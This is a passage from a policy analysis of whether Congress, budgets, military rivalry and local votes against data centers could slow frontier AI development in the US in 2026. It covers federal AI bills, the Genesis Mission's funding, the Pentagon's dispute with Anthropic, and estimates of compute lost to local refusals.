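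Some bills would only require monitoring. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors, but it would give nobody the authority to slow that development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, including those of chief executives.

### Who would benefit from a law?

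David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A rich company can afford evaluators and paperwork that would ruin a small competitor, so it may welcome rules that look like a burden.

This suspicion gets some support from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on October 16. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already is. The Next Web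 reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The objection fits the November plan less well. A waiting period before a strong model can help build the next one would mainly burden frontier companies, including Anthropic. A power to block training could hurt a large developer as badly as a small one. The July FRONTIER Act tied its heaviest duties to spending on AI, a fairly simple way to protect small companies. Still, the details of such laws matter a lot, and AI companies have more people working on those details than anyone else.

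Safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint. The September letter to the Senate insisted that the government, not the companies, must set the standards and that audits must be compulsory and independent. The FRONTIER Act still falls short of this because it has no binding standards. The SAFE AI Act does better, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A model at the frontier when the bill passed would probably be far behind by then. The emergency power to halt models, however, would apply almost at once.

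The companies also disagree about what they should slow down. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Waiting for the industry to agree on a plan could delay legislation for a long time.

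### Campaign money and the new Congress

AI companies and investors prepared early for the 2026 midterms. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in initial commitments. The fund backed a light national standard for AI in place of state laws. Meta set up separate funds for state elections.

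Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, started the main opposing group, Public First, and hoped to raise $50 million for candidates favoring AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the group's political arm, so the industry was funding both sides. These figures are commitments and targets from early in the campaign, and they don't show what each side had spent by election day. Hashim and colleagues expect the sums in 2028 to be much larger than those in 2026.

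Neither side's spending has yet produced a federal law. Both sides need new legislation to get what they want most, and each probably has enough money to help block the other's bills. The resulting deadlock is tolerable for the companies that oppose restrictions.

The Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and the Speaker, so Johnson will no longer decide what reaches the House floor. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI. Democrats will also be able to call hearings and demand documents, which can embarrass a company even if no law passes.

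However, every bill from the old Congress will have to start again, and a restrictive bill will still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, plus either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Johnson fits Tsebelis's idea of an absorbed veto player because he and Trump took much the same position on restrictions in September. Removing Johnson may therefore make few additional laws possible as long as Trump keeps his veto.

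Trump may be open to some control over AI. His administration negotiated the September accord and, according to Hashim and colleagues, informally approves new models. He might sign a law that formalized such arrangements, particularly if the White House kept the power. Accepting a halt would be a far bigger change for a president who has called AI the greatest engine of economic development in history.

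### Why Erlander's delay doesn't carry over

Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, also led a divided party and put off deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Swedish scientists continued preparatory work, but the Riksdag still had to authorize building the weapons. AI developers can finish and sell a stronger model without such authorization while Congress waits.

The delay also helped Erlander's opponents win over the public. American critics of AI may be gaining in the same way, since polls show wide support for slowing down and the December bills are much tougher than the June draft. But the companies are gaining as well, because each year of delay adds data centers and more customers and investors who would lose money if development stopped. Their objections would make a future halt harder.

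To get Erlander's kind of delay, Congress would have to pass a law forbidding some next step until a later vote. Amodei's waiting period is a small example, although it would end automatically after two or three months. Members who could never agree on a permanent ban might accept a temporary one, much as both camps in Erlander's party accepted waiting. But a temporary ban, like a permanent one, would need 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature.

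## Can budget cuts or military rivalries stop it?

Congress can deny money to a public AI program, much as the Swiss government did to its nuclear bomb studies. It can't do this to private developers, because customers and investors pay for their work. Rivalry between military services looks like an even weaker obstacle. The US armed forces are buying AI out of a very large budget, and the companies would lose only a small part of their income if the military stopped buying.

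### A program that does need Congress

The Genesis Mission is an American AI effort that depends on public money. Donald Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. Its goal is to double the productivity of science within a decade, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department's national laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, which Genesis is meant to connect to experimental facilities, scientific data and AI models on one platform.

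The program had 297 projects by the end of its first year. In October 2026, twelve of them shared $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). One team will simulate a fusion device, another will design enzymes, and a group led by Fermilab, a physics laboratory, will use AI to design microchips that survive extreme cold and radiation. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that an earlier round of $320 million went largely to national laboratories. These projects apply AI to science rather than trying to build the next frontier model.

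About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, such as compute and access to their models (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The agencies made their pledge when total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), so some of the $5 billion is probably money they would have spent on research anyway.

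For 2027, the White House also requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees Genesis. Both chambers refused the request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the administration had wanted to take the money from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, and the House committee's report neither mentions nor funds the office. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft that recommends at most $467.8 million, about 39% of the request, for Genesis work in three of the department's offices.

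Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson that the program could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. So a legislature can still hold back a public AI program by refusing to fund it.

The legislators turned down a new office and an unusual way of paying for it, but they were willing to fund much of the work. The administration had asked for a 13% cut to the department's Office of Science, but the House Appropriations Committee gave it a 3.3% increase. The committee also added $59 million for the office's advanced computing program, whose machines already serve Genesis. It promoted its bill as increasing support for AI, including Genesis, but wanted more detail on what Genesis would cost, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists.

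Genesis draws on the budgets of some 15 agencies, and no single committee controls all of them. Swiss bomb planners could not spread their funding this way, because it had to appear separately in the budget.

Officials may also move money that Congress meant for something else. Zhang writes that Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Earlier in 2026, senior Democrats on the appropriations committees accused the Energy Department of illegally shifting hundreds of millions of dollars from clean energy research to a geothermal program. They asked Congress's auditors to investigate, according to Picon (2026), in *Dems request probe of DOE geothermal funding announcement*. That dispute didn't involve AI, but if the Democrats were right, a department can partly get around Congress's refusal to fund something by spending another program's money.

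Even a complete refusal to fund Genesis would have little effect on frontier AI. The disputed $1.2 billion is what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invest in about half a day. Genesis relies on the companies' models and computers far more than they rely on it. If Congress closed the program, laboratories and universities would lose grants, while the companies would get back some compute to sell to others.

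### How a late budget softens a refusal

Congress had not passed the 2027 budget when the fiscal year began in October 2026. On September 1 the House passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that funds the government, usually at the previous year's levels. It lasted until December 11, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026).

Suppose a research program received $300 million last year. Its supporters want $900 million and its opponents want to close it. If Congress passes nothing, the program gets no new money and the opponents come close to winning. If Congress passes a continuing resolution instead, the program gets about $25 million a month, the same rate as last year. The opponents then need to win a vote to close it, as the supporters do to expand it.

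A continuing resolution therefore changes the default from no funding to last year's budget, which removes much of the advantage that yearly appropriations give to opponents of a program. New programs don't get this protection, because these resolutions usually forbid agencies to start work that Congress did not fund the year before.

| What Congress does | Program that received $300 million last year | New office asking for $1.2 billion | Private developer |
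|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the budget as requested | Receives what it asked for | $1.2 billion | No direct effect |
| Passes a continuing resolution | About $25 million a month | Usually nothing | No direct effect |
| Passes nothing | Most new spending stops | Nothing | May wait for payment from government customers |

The December deadline followed this pattern. Neither chamber had finished the twelve annual spending bills, and without an agreement federal agencies faced their third funding lapse of the year. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said everybody was talking about another continuing resolution, probably until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had reportedly suggested March 31. Negotiators still had no deal on December 7, four days before the deadline, but lawmakers expected to see the text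 of a bill that day (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*).

Another extension would be better for Genesis than a lapse, but it would limit its growth. A fixed budget also pays for a smaller share of frontier AI work each year, because the companies keep spending more. This is a budgetary form of the drift that Galvin and Hacker describe.

Some public money avoids the yearly vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 2025 budget law gave the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads $115 million for AI, to spend through fiscal 2029. Opponents of that work would need Congress to pass a law to take the money back.

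### Britain's canceled supercomputer

Britain went further than Congress and shelved public AI projects. In August 2024 the new Labour government withdrew £1.3 billion that its Conservative predecessor had promised for computing. Of this, £800 million was for a very powerful supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for academics and small companies. Ministers said the Conservatives had never set the money aside.

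The treasury was short of money, and the projects had few defenders in the new cabinet. There was no party split or hostile vote in Parliament. Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million preparing a building for its machine.

The cut lasted less than a year. In January 2025 the government adopted a plan to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June it promised Edinburgh up to £750 million for a new supercomputer. The same party was in power throughout, but it had come to see public computing as part of its plan for economic growth.

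The cuts delayed the public projects but didn't halt them, and they had no visible effect on private ones. Google DeepMind, the most important AI developer in Britain, uses Google's computers. British academics without a rich company behind them suffered most. Budget cuts like these can increase the private sector's share of a national push, because researchers who can't get public computing time have a good reason to join a company that has its own computers.

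### What if states ended their tax breaks?

Governments also support AI through tax exemptions. Most American states charge sales tax on computers and other equipment, but about three dozen exempt large data centers. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, gave up about $1.6 billion this way in fiscal 2025. In less than two years, Texas raised its estimate of its own exemption's cost for fiscal 2025 from $130 million to about $1 billion.

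Removing a tax exemption would cost a company $600 million if it put $10 billion of equipment into a data center and the tax rate were 6%. The company would owe more when it replaced the chips, which it might do after about six years. Equipment is only part of the project's cost, which also includes the building, land and electricity, so the total would rise by perhaps 3% or 4%.

Whether this would drive a project away depends partly on what neighboring states charge. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of many kinds of business incentive and estimated that they typically determine only 2% to 25% of location decisions. The share for data centers is probably above that range, because their owners spend so much on equipment and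 can often choose among several states. But even the auditors' estimate covers only investment in Virginia, and a company that went to Ohio instead would still build its data center.

If every state ended its exemption, companies could not avoid the tax by moving to another state. If half of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026 went on equipment that is now exempt, a 6% tax would cost them about $22 billion, or 3% of their investment. They could pay it, but it would take about a third of their free cash flow from the latest twelve months. A company that relied on borrowing would feel the effect sooner. The tax would probably lead companies that are already short of cash to build somewhat less, and perhaps later.

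Getting three dozen legislatures to act would be very hard, and inaction favors the industry because a tax exemption, unlike a grant, usually continues until legislators repeal it or it expires. Virginia's exemption runs until 2035, and the largest investors can qualify for extensions to 2040 or 2050. Ending it earlier would require getting a bill through both chambers and past the governor. Some towns and counties would also lobby to keep data centers because they collect property taxes from them.

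States are more likely to change the terms of their support for data centers than to withdraw it. In 2025 Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for the electricity that data centers use, which gave the state some revenue from the industry, but it extended the exemption for their equipment to 35 years.

### What the military buys

The Pentagon doesn't have a single AI budget that Congress could cut, because AI is spread across drones, intelligence analysis, logistics, office software and many secret programs. The fiscal 2026 request was the first to list spending on autonomous systems separately, at $13.4 billion. That included about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, roughly $2.4 billion for vessels on and under the sea, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software to make the different systems work together. Only about $200 million was specifically for AI and automation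 technology.

Most of that money therefore buys machines that use AI, not the training of frontier models. The Pentagon gets general-purpose models from the companies that sell them to everyone else. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts were worth at most $800 million, less than the four largest spenders invest in half a day.

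The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for defense, which the committee calls the largest annual investment in defense in American history, adjusted for inflation. It adds about $92 billion to the administration's discretionary request, for areas such as munitions, shipbuilding, missile defense and drones. The committee also complains that the armed forces spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution for the first time. Late budgets can hurt a military AI program, as they do Genesis, but the senators who write the defense bill want to speed up this kind of technology.

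### Rivalry in a rich military

In Sweden, the army and the navy turned against the bomb partly because they expected the air force to get the money. American services also compete, and they now compete over AI. Around 2020, each of the three large services was developing its own network to connect sensors and weapons, with software to sort the data and suggest targets. The Air Force had the Advanced Battle Management System, the Army had Project Convergence and the Navy had Project Overmatch. Critics complained that the job required a shared network.

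Congress gave the Air Force only about half of what it requested for the system in the 2021 budget, mainly because legislators and auditors doubted the plan. There is little sign that the Army or Navy organized the cut. The three projects are better evidence that the services duplicate each other's work than that they try to sabotage each other's AI. Clear public evidence of such sabotage is hard to find, though rivals within a military don't usually publicize what they are doing.

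Sweden's services were fighting over a tight budget. When there is enough money, rivalry can instead produce two programs where one would have been enough. In the 1950s, when the United States was spending heavily on missiles, the Army developed the Jupiter and the Air Force the Thor, although the two had about the same range and much the same purpose. Neither service persuaded the government to drop the other's missile before both were in use.

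AI is also easier for the military services to share than a bomb. Every service can buy drones, and all of them can use the same language model for paperwork at the same time. An admiral who resents the Air Force's AI budget has more to gain by asking for a naval AI budget than by arguing that the military should do without AI.

This could change if money became scarce. Cohen reports that American operations in 2026 ran down munitions stocks, and that the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, put the cost of rebuilding them at $45 billion. A service that had to choose between missiles now and autonomous aircraft in five years might well choose the missiles. An expensive failure could have a similar effect, because a drone program with an overrun like that of the Swiss Mirages would make legislators suspicious of the next request.

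But the damage would be mostly to military AI. A Swedish bomb had no customers outside the military, so when the officers stopped asking for it, few people still wanted to pay for it. If American officers stopped asking for AI, the developers of frontier models would lose a prestigious customer, but they would keep training models and selling them to banks, hospitals, programmers and the public. Companies that make only autonomous weapons would be in trouble, and a few might close.

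### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, in 2026. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks under one of the July 2025 contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide what the military may do.

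Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions before the Pentagon's deadline of February 27. That day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he would label the company a supply chain risk. The government typically gives that label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

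Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found Claude was no meaningful threat to national security and the supply chain risk label was "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, explains that under her ruling the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else, but may not use the disagreement to order other agencies to cut ties or to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

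The administration was divided by then. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised doubts about it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Anthropic was still among the companies that signed the administration's safety accord that month.

The Pentagon won in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington, which found "ample support" for the label on September 25, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was considering what to do next (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision kept the company out of military contracts. At that point, Anthropic was still refusing the Pentagon's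 terms.

Neither side stopped the other's AI work, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer had warned the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It may have lost some of that, since nobody knows how much it would otherwise have sold. But it took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, so the most it could have earned from the 2025 contract was about one day's sales.

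The quarrel is an imperfect test of whether the state could slow AI by withdrawing its support, because the Pentagon was trying to get more use out of AI and punished a supplier for setting limits. Other developers could reasonably conclude that limits are bad for business, which would speed up military AI if it had any effect.

The most dangerous measure for Anthropic was the ban on unrelated business with military contractors. Amazon and Google supply much of its compute, and both also sell to the Pentagon. If they had been forced to choose and had kept the Pentagon as a customer, Anthropic would have lost many of the machines it uses to train and run Claude, which would have hurt it far more than losing a $200 million contract.

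A president who wanted to slow AI could try the same method on several developers without asking Congress for money or a new law. But that would be an exercise of executive power, not a veto available to a divided party, a budget committee or an unhappy general. Developers would sue, as Anthropic did, and Lin's ruling gives them a good argument.

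## Can voters and local governments stop it by refusing data centers?

By November 13, 2026, American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers that year, and all but one of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Congress passed no law restraining frontier AI in that time, so a few dozen towns did more than Congress to block AI projects. But companies kept building elsewhere, and the refusals seem to have delayed or moved compute more than they reduced it.

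A large data center often needs rezoned land and several permits, so inaction by a town favors opponents, who lack this advantage in Congress. A few hundred votes may also be enough to keep a data center out of a small American town, whereas Swiss opponents of nuclear weapons needed a national majority.

### Forty-six wins and one loss

Most of the voting took place on November 3, in ten states. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters took the restrictive side and that citizens, not officials, had started more than half of the measures. The measures that Whalen (2026) describes in *Voters across the country reject data centers* include temporary pauses, limits on energy use and nonbinding votes, so Mahoney overstates the result in writing that nearly every town either banned construction or stopped all its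 planned facilities.

The examples below come mainly from Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* and The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*.

| Kind of measure | Place | Result | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | North Berwick, Maine | Passed with 78% | Build in another town |
| 180-day ban | Seven other Maine towns | Passed | Wait, or build in another town |
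| Voter approval for special tax districts above $10 million | Port Washington, Wisconsin | Passed, 66% to 34% | Ask the voters, or do without the tax district |
| Independent reviews and hearings for large projects | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed, 24% to 76% | Apply under the old rules |
| Bonds for a data center | Clarksville, Arkansas | Passed on December 1 | Continue building |
| Ban at 25 megawatts or more | Mandan, North Dakota | Vote due on December 15 | Build something smaller |

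Another common type is the zoning referendum, in which opponents petition to undo a council's decision to rezone land for a particular data center. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of an ordinance that rezoned 838 acres submitted 21,029 valid signatures and needed only 15,611.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the one exception in November, when its voters rejected tighter reviews of data centers. The reviews would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there for Oracle. Residents had learned of that project only about three weeks before construction began, a campaigner told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, and the mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company. The mayor, who opposed the tighter reviews, did not think the result was a simple verdict on data centers, according to Greenwood (2026),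 in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

Opponents lost again in Clarksville. The city council had approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm, and residents collected 425 signatures to force votes on the two ordinances. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reports that voters upheld the bonds on December 1, when the project was already under construction. In such deals, the company normally repays the bonds, while the city formally owns the property and leases it back, which lowers the company's taxes. A no vote would have made the project more expensive but would not have forbidden it. Including Clarksville, opponents had won 46 of 49 votes.

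Two more votes were due later that month. Hollis, Maine, was to vote on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium covering any data center of at least 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. In November, the town's board had lowered the threshold from 25,000 square feet. In Mandan, more than 700 residents had signed a petition for a ban aimed at a $3.4 billion project by the developer Stark Power, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

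Mandan's limit of 25 megawatts would still allow a lot of computing. A recent Nvidia chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site just under the limit could hold about 12,000 of them. If each did a quadrillion operations a second, together they would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

The opponents' record also leaves out petitions that failed before anybody voted. In Missouri, a judge in Independence ruled in March that a tax incentive for a data center was not subject to a referendum, and opponents in Joplin collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. Campaigners presumably also put more effort into places where they expected to win.

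### What the voters objected to

Voters' complaints were mostly local. Whalen lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. Achterling (2026), in *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall*, reports that residents at an open house in Mandan worried about infrastructure costs, constant noise and how close the site was to three schools. Jamil Davis, who organizes Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door.

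Like the Swiss legislators who were angry about fighter aircraft, these voters may not object to the technology itself. A campaign against data centers can attract people who use AI every day but don't want turbines near a school.

But these allies may leave once their own complaints are resolved. A developer can pay for new power lines, install quieter cooling or offer the town money. Rogelberg reports that companies including OpenAI began promoting their projects with promises of local benefits. Residents worried about their electricity bills might accept such an offer, and the town would then set conditions on the project instead of refusing it.

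### Statewide bans

On July 14, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on very large new data centers. She didn't need the legislature because these data centers already required state environmental permits, which she could pause. Her press release, published on WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, limits the pause to one year, during which the state will write rules to protect electricity customers and the environment. She also promises a plan to share money from new data centers with local communities, which suggests that she expects building to resume. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) reports that the order stopped about $10 billion of development.

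Maine nearly became the first state with a data center moratorium when its legislature passed one earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In November, Maine elected larger Democratic majorities and a new governor, Hannah Pingree, who has said she would sign a ban. Replacing a single veto player may therefore be enough to change the law in Maine, whereas replacing the Speaker was not enough in Washington.

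A ban in Maine would probably have little effect on the industry. Ellsworth considered a pause even though it had received no inquiries from developers (Martin, 2026, *Ellsworth weighs temporary ban on data center development*). Dover-Foxcroft discussed a six-month ban, though a data center was also unlikely there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*). Bans like these don't remove any planned compute, but they reduce the number of places a developer could try later.

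Ohio would matter more, since it has many data centers. Campaigners there wanted a constitutional ban on new ones above 25 megawatts, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) reports that they needed 413,487 valid signatures by July 1 to get it on the November ballot. The Ohio votes in November were local, in 21 municipalities. Legislators in 14 states introduced statewide moratorium bills in early 2026, according to *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centers. Both Republicans and Democrats sponsored the bills, but most did not advance.

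Some House Democrats want a national moratorium. One of them is James McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the House floor. He is in line to lead the committee when his party takes over in January. His support could get a moratorium to a vote in the House, but the Senate could still block the bill, as could Donald Trump, who has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor".

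### How much compute do the refusals remove?

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). A firm called Relae counted only cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

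The losses over the three quarters add up to about $262 billion, which is about 9% of the more than $3 trillion that the four largest spenders and Oracle have committed. The cancellations alone come to about 2%. The $262 billion total combines figures from two trackers and includes projects that were only delayed. The comparison is also loose because the commitments cover the whole world and include things other than data centers, and many of the blocked projects belonged to other firms.

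Electrical capacity is a better guide to compute than cost. A campus proposed for Janesville, Wisconsin, would have had 800 megawatts and cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News. At that price, the $64 billion in projects canceled in the third quarter would be 6.4 gigawatts. But the Janesville figure probably leaves out most of the chips. A data center with its chips costs roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the loss would be only about 1.3 gigawatts.

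In late 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that American data centers would need 74 to 132 gigawatts by 2028. The third-quarter cancellations equal 1% to 9% of that, depending on which figures are right. A full year at the same rate would come to 4% to 35%. The top of that range would be a serious loss, but only if every canceled project had been real and no developer found another site. Developers often propose several sites when they need only one, so the true loss is probably much smaller.

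Meanwhile, construction starts are still rising fast nationwide, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, and the four largest spenders are investing far more than they did a year ago. But many projects are late, and up to half of the capacity due in 2026 could be delayed, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). Local opposition can't be responsible for all of these delays, because developers also wait years for transformers, gas turbines and grid connections.

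### Losing two sites out of ten

Suppose a company plans ten data centers of equal size, all due to open on the same day. Two towns refuse, and the replacement sites open 18 months late.

| What happens | Sites open at first | Sites open after 18 months | New capacity lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 10 | 10 | None |
| Two refusals, both sites replaced | 8 | 10 | 6% |
| Two refusals, neither replaced | 8 | 8 | 20% |
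| Every town refuses, including any later ones | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With eight sites instead of ten, a training run takes five months instead of four, so the company's next model is a month late or slightly smaller. After a year and a half, the refusals no longer affect what the company can train.

Repeated refusals cause a larger shortfall than a single round of them, but the shortfall levels off while the total number of sites keeps growing. If the company plans ten new sites every year and refusals always delay two of them by 18 months, it is short by three sites on average (two a year for a year and a half). After five years it has about 47 sites instead of 50.

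Only the last row resembles a halt, and even there the company could keep training models in its existing data centers. Halting its work would require closing those too, which local voters have rarely tried to do.

### Three countries that paused

Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all restricted new data centers, either nationwide or in their main market. They did so because power and land were scarce, and all three pauses began before the current AI boom.

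In Ireland, restrictions mostly delayed projects. From late 2021 the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new data centers around Dublin, and expected this to last until 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because companies that already had connection agreements kept building and filling their sites. In December 2025 the energy regulator began to allow new connections again, on condition that the data centers provide generation or storage to match their demand.

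The Netherlands did lose a project, a very large data center that Meta wanted to build at Zeewolde on farmland partly owned by the state. The town council approved it in December 2021. Two months later the government announced a nine-month national pause on the biggest sites, and in March 2022 local parties that opposed the project did well in the town's elections. The Dutch Senate also asked the government not to cooperate in selling the land. Meta gave up on Zeewolde that summer. By then it was planning a data center in Spain, though it may have wanted both. The Dutch government later restricted the largest data centers to a few areas in the north, where Google and Microsoft already had sites.

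Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and lifted the pause in 2022. It then approved small amounts of capacity on strict terms, starting with about 80 megawatts for four operators in 2023. Much of the demand moved across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Johor had around 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. Three years later, it had well over 1,000 megawatts built, under construction or planned.

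None of the three pauses ended the industry in the country that imposed it. A pause in one American state would probably send developers to neighboring states, much as Singapore's sent them across the border, since they could keep the same currency, suppliers and most of the same laws. A national pause would be harder to escape, but existing sites would keep running, as in Ireland, and some new ones would be built abroad.

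### Ways around a refusal

When a town refuses a data center, the developer's simplest option is to move to another town. Developers also contest refusals, and TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that some have already won.

The federal government can offer its own land, where local zoning usually has less force. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, for AI data centers and power plants. A data center on federal land still needs electricity and water, so a state that opposed it would keep some influence over it.

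Congress could also limit what towns may refuse, as it did with mobile phone service. Under a 1996 law, local governments can't ban the service or reject a cell tower over fears about radio waves if the tower meets federal limits. A similar law for data centers would have to pass the same veto points that defeated federal preemption of state AI laws, and members would be voting to override their own constituents shortly after the industry's 46 local defeats. State legislatures could do it more easily, since towns and counties get most of their powers from the state.

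Voters can't pass a national ban on data centers themselves, because the US Constitution doesn't provide for a national referendum. Citizens can put measures on the ballot in 23 states, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Even if all 23 banned large data centers, developers could still build in the other 27.

### Could land and power become the tightest limit?

Opponents could reply that refusals seem ineffective only because there have been too few of them. Suppose developers can find 100 sites a year with enough land and electricity, but have the chips and money for only 60 data centers. If towns refuse 30 sites, developers can still build all 60, though with some delay. If towns refuse 50, developers can build only 50, and each further refusal prevents one more. The effect of the first 40 refusals would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the next 20.

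Some evidence suggests that developers are running out of spare sites. Cancellations more than doubled in a year, and opposition groups were active in 49 states by the spring. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that local and state governments have also begun to write restrictions before anyone proposes a project, so the next town a developer tries may already have said no. The delays that Patrizio reports suggest that power and equipment are already scarce, and a refusal sets a developer back further when the alternative site has to wait years for electricity.

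Developers can adapt, however. Stark Power's plan for Mandan includes its own gas-fired generation, which reduces its dependence on the grid but gives the neighbors another reason to object. Companies can also train one model across several smaller data centers, though training is somewhat slower. Or they can pay more. A town that turns down a data center for $5 million a year might accept it for $50 million, and the difference is small for a company spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

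If data center sites did become the tightest limit on compute, its growth would slow, and opponents might get the time they want for safety work or legislation. The delay would be substantial, and probably the largest that local politics could produce. But it would also give developers a stronger reason to look for methods that get more out of each chip.

### Would people vote to slow AI itself?

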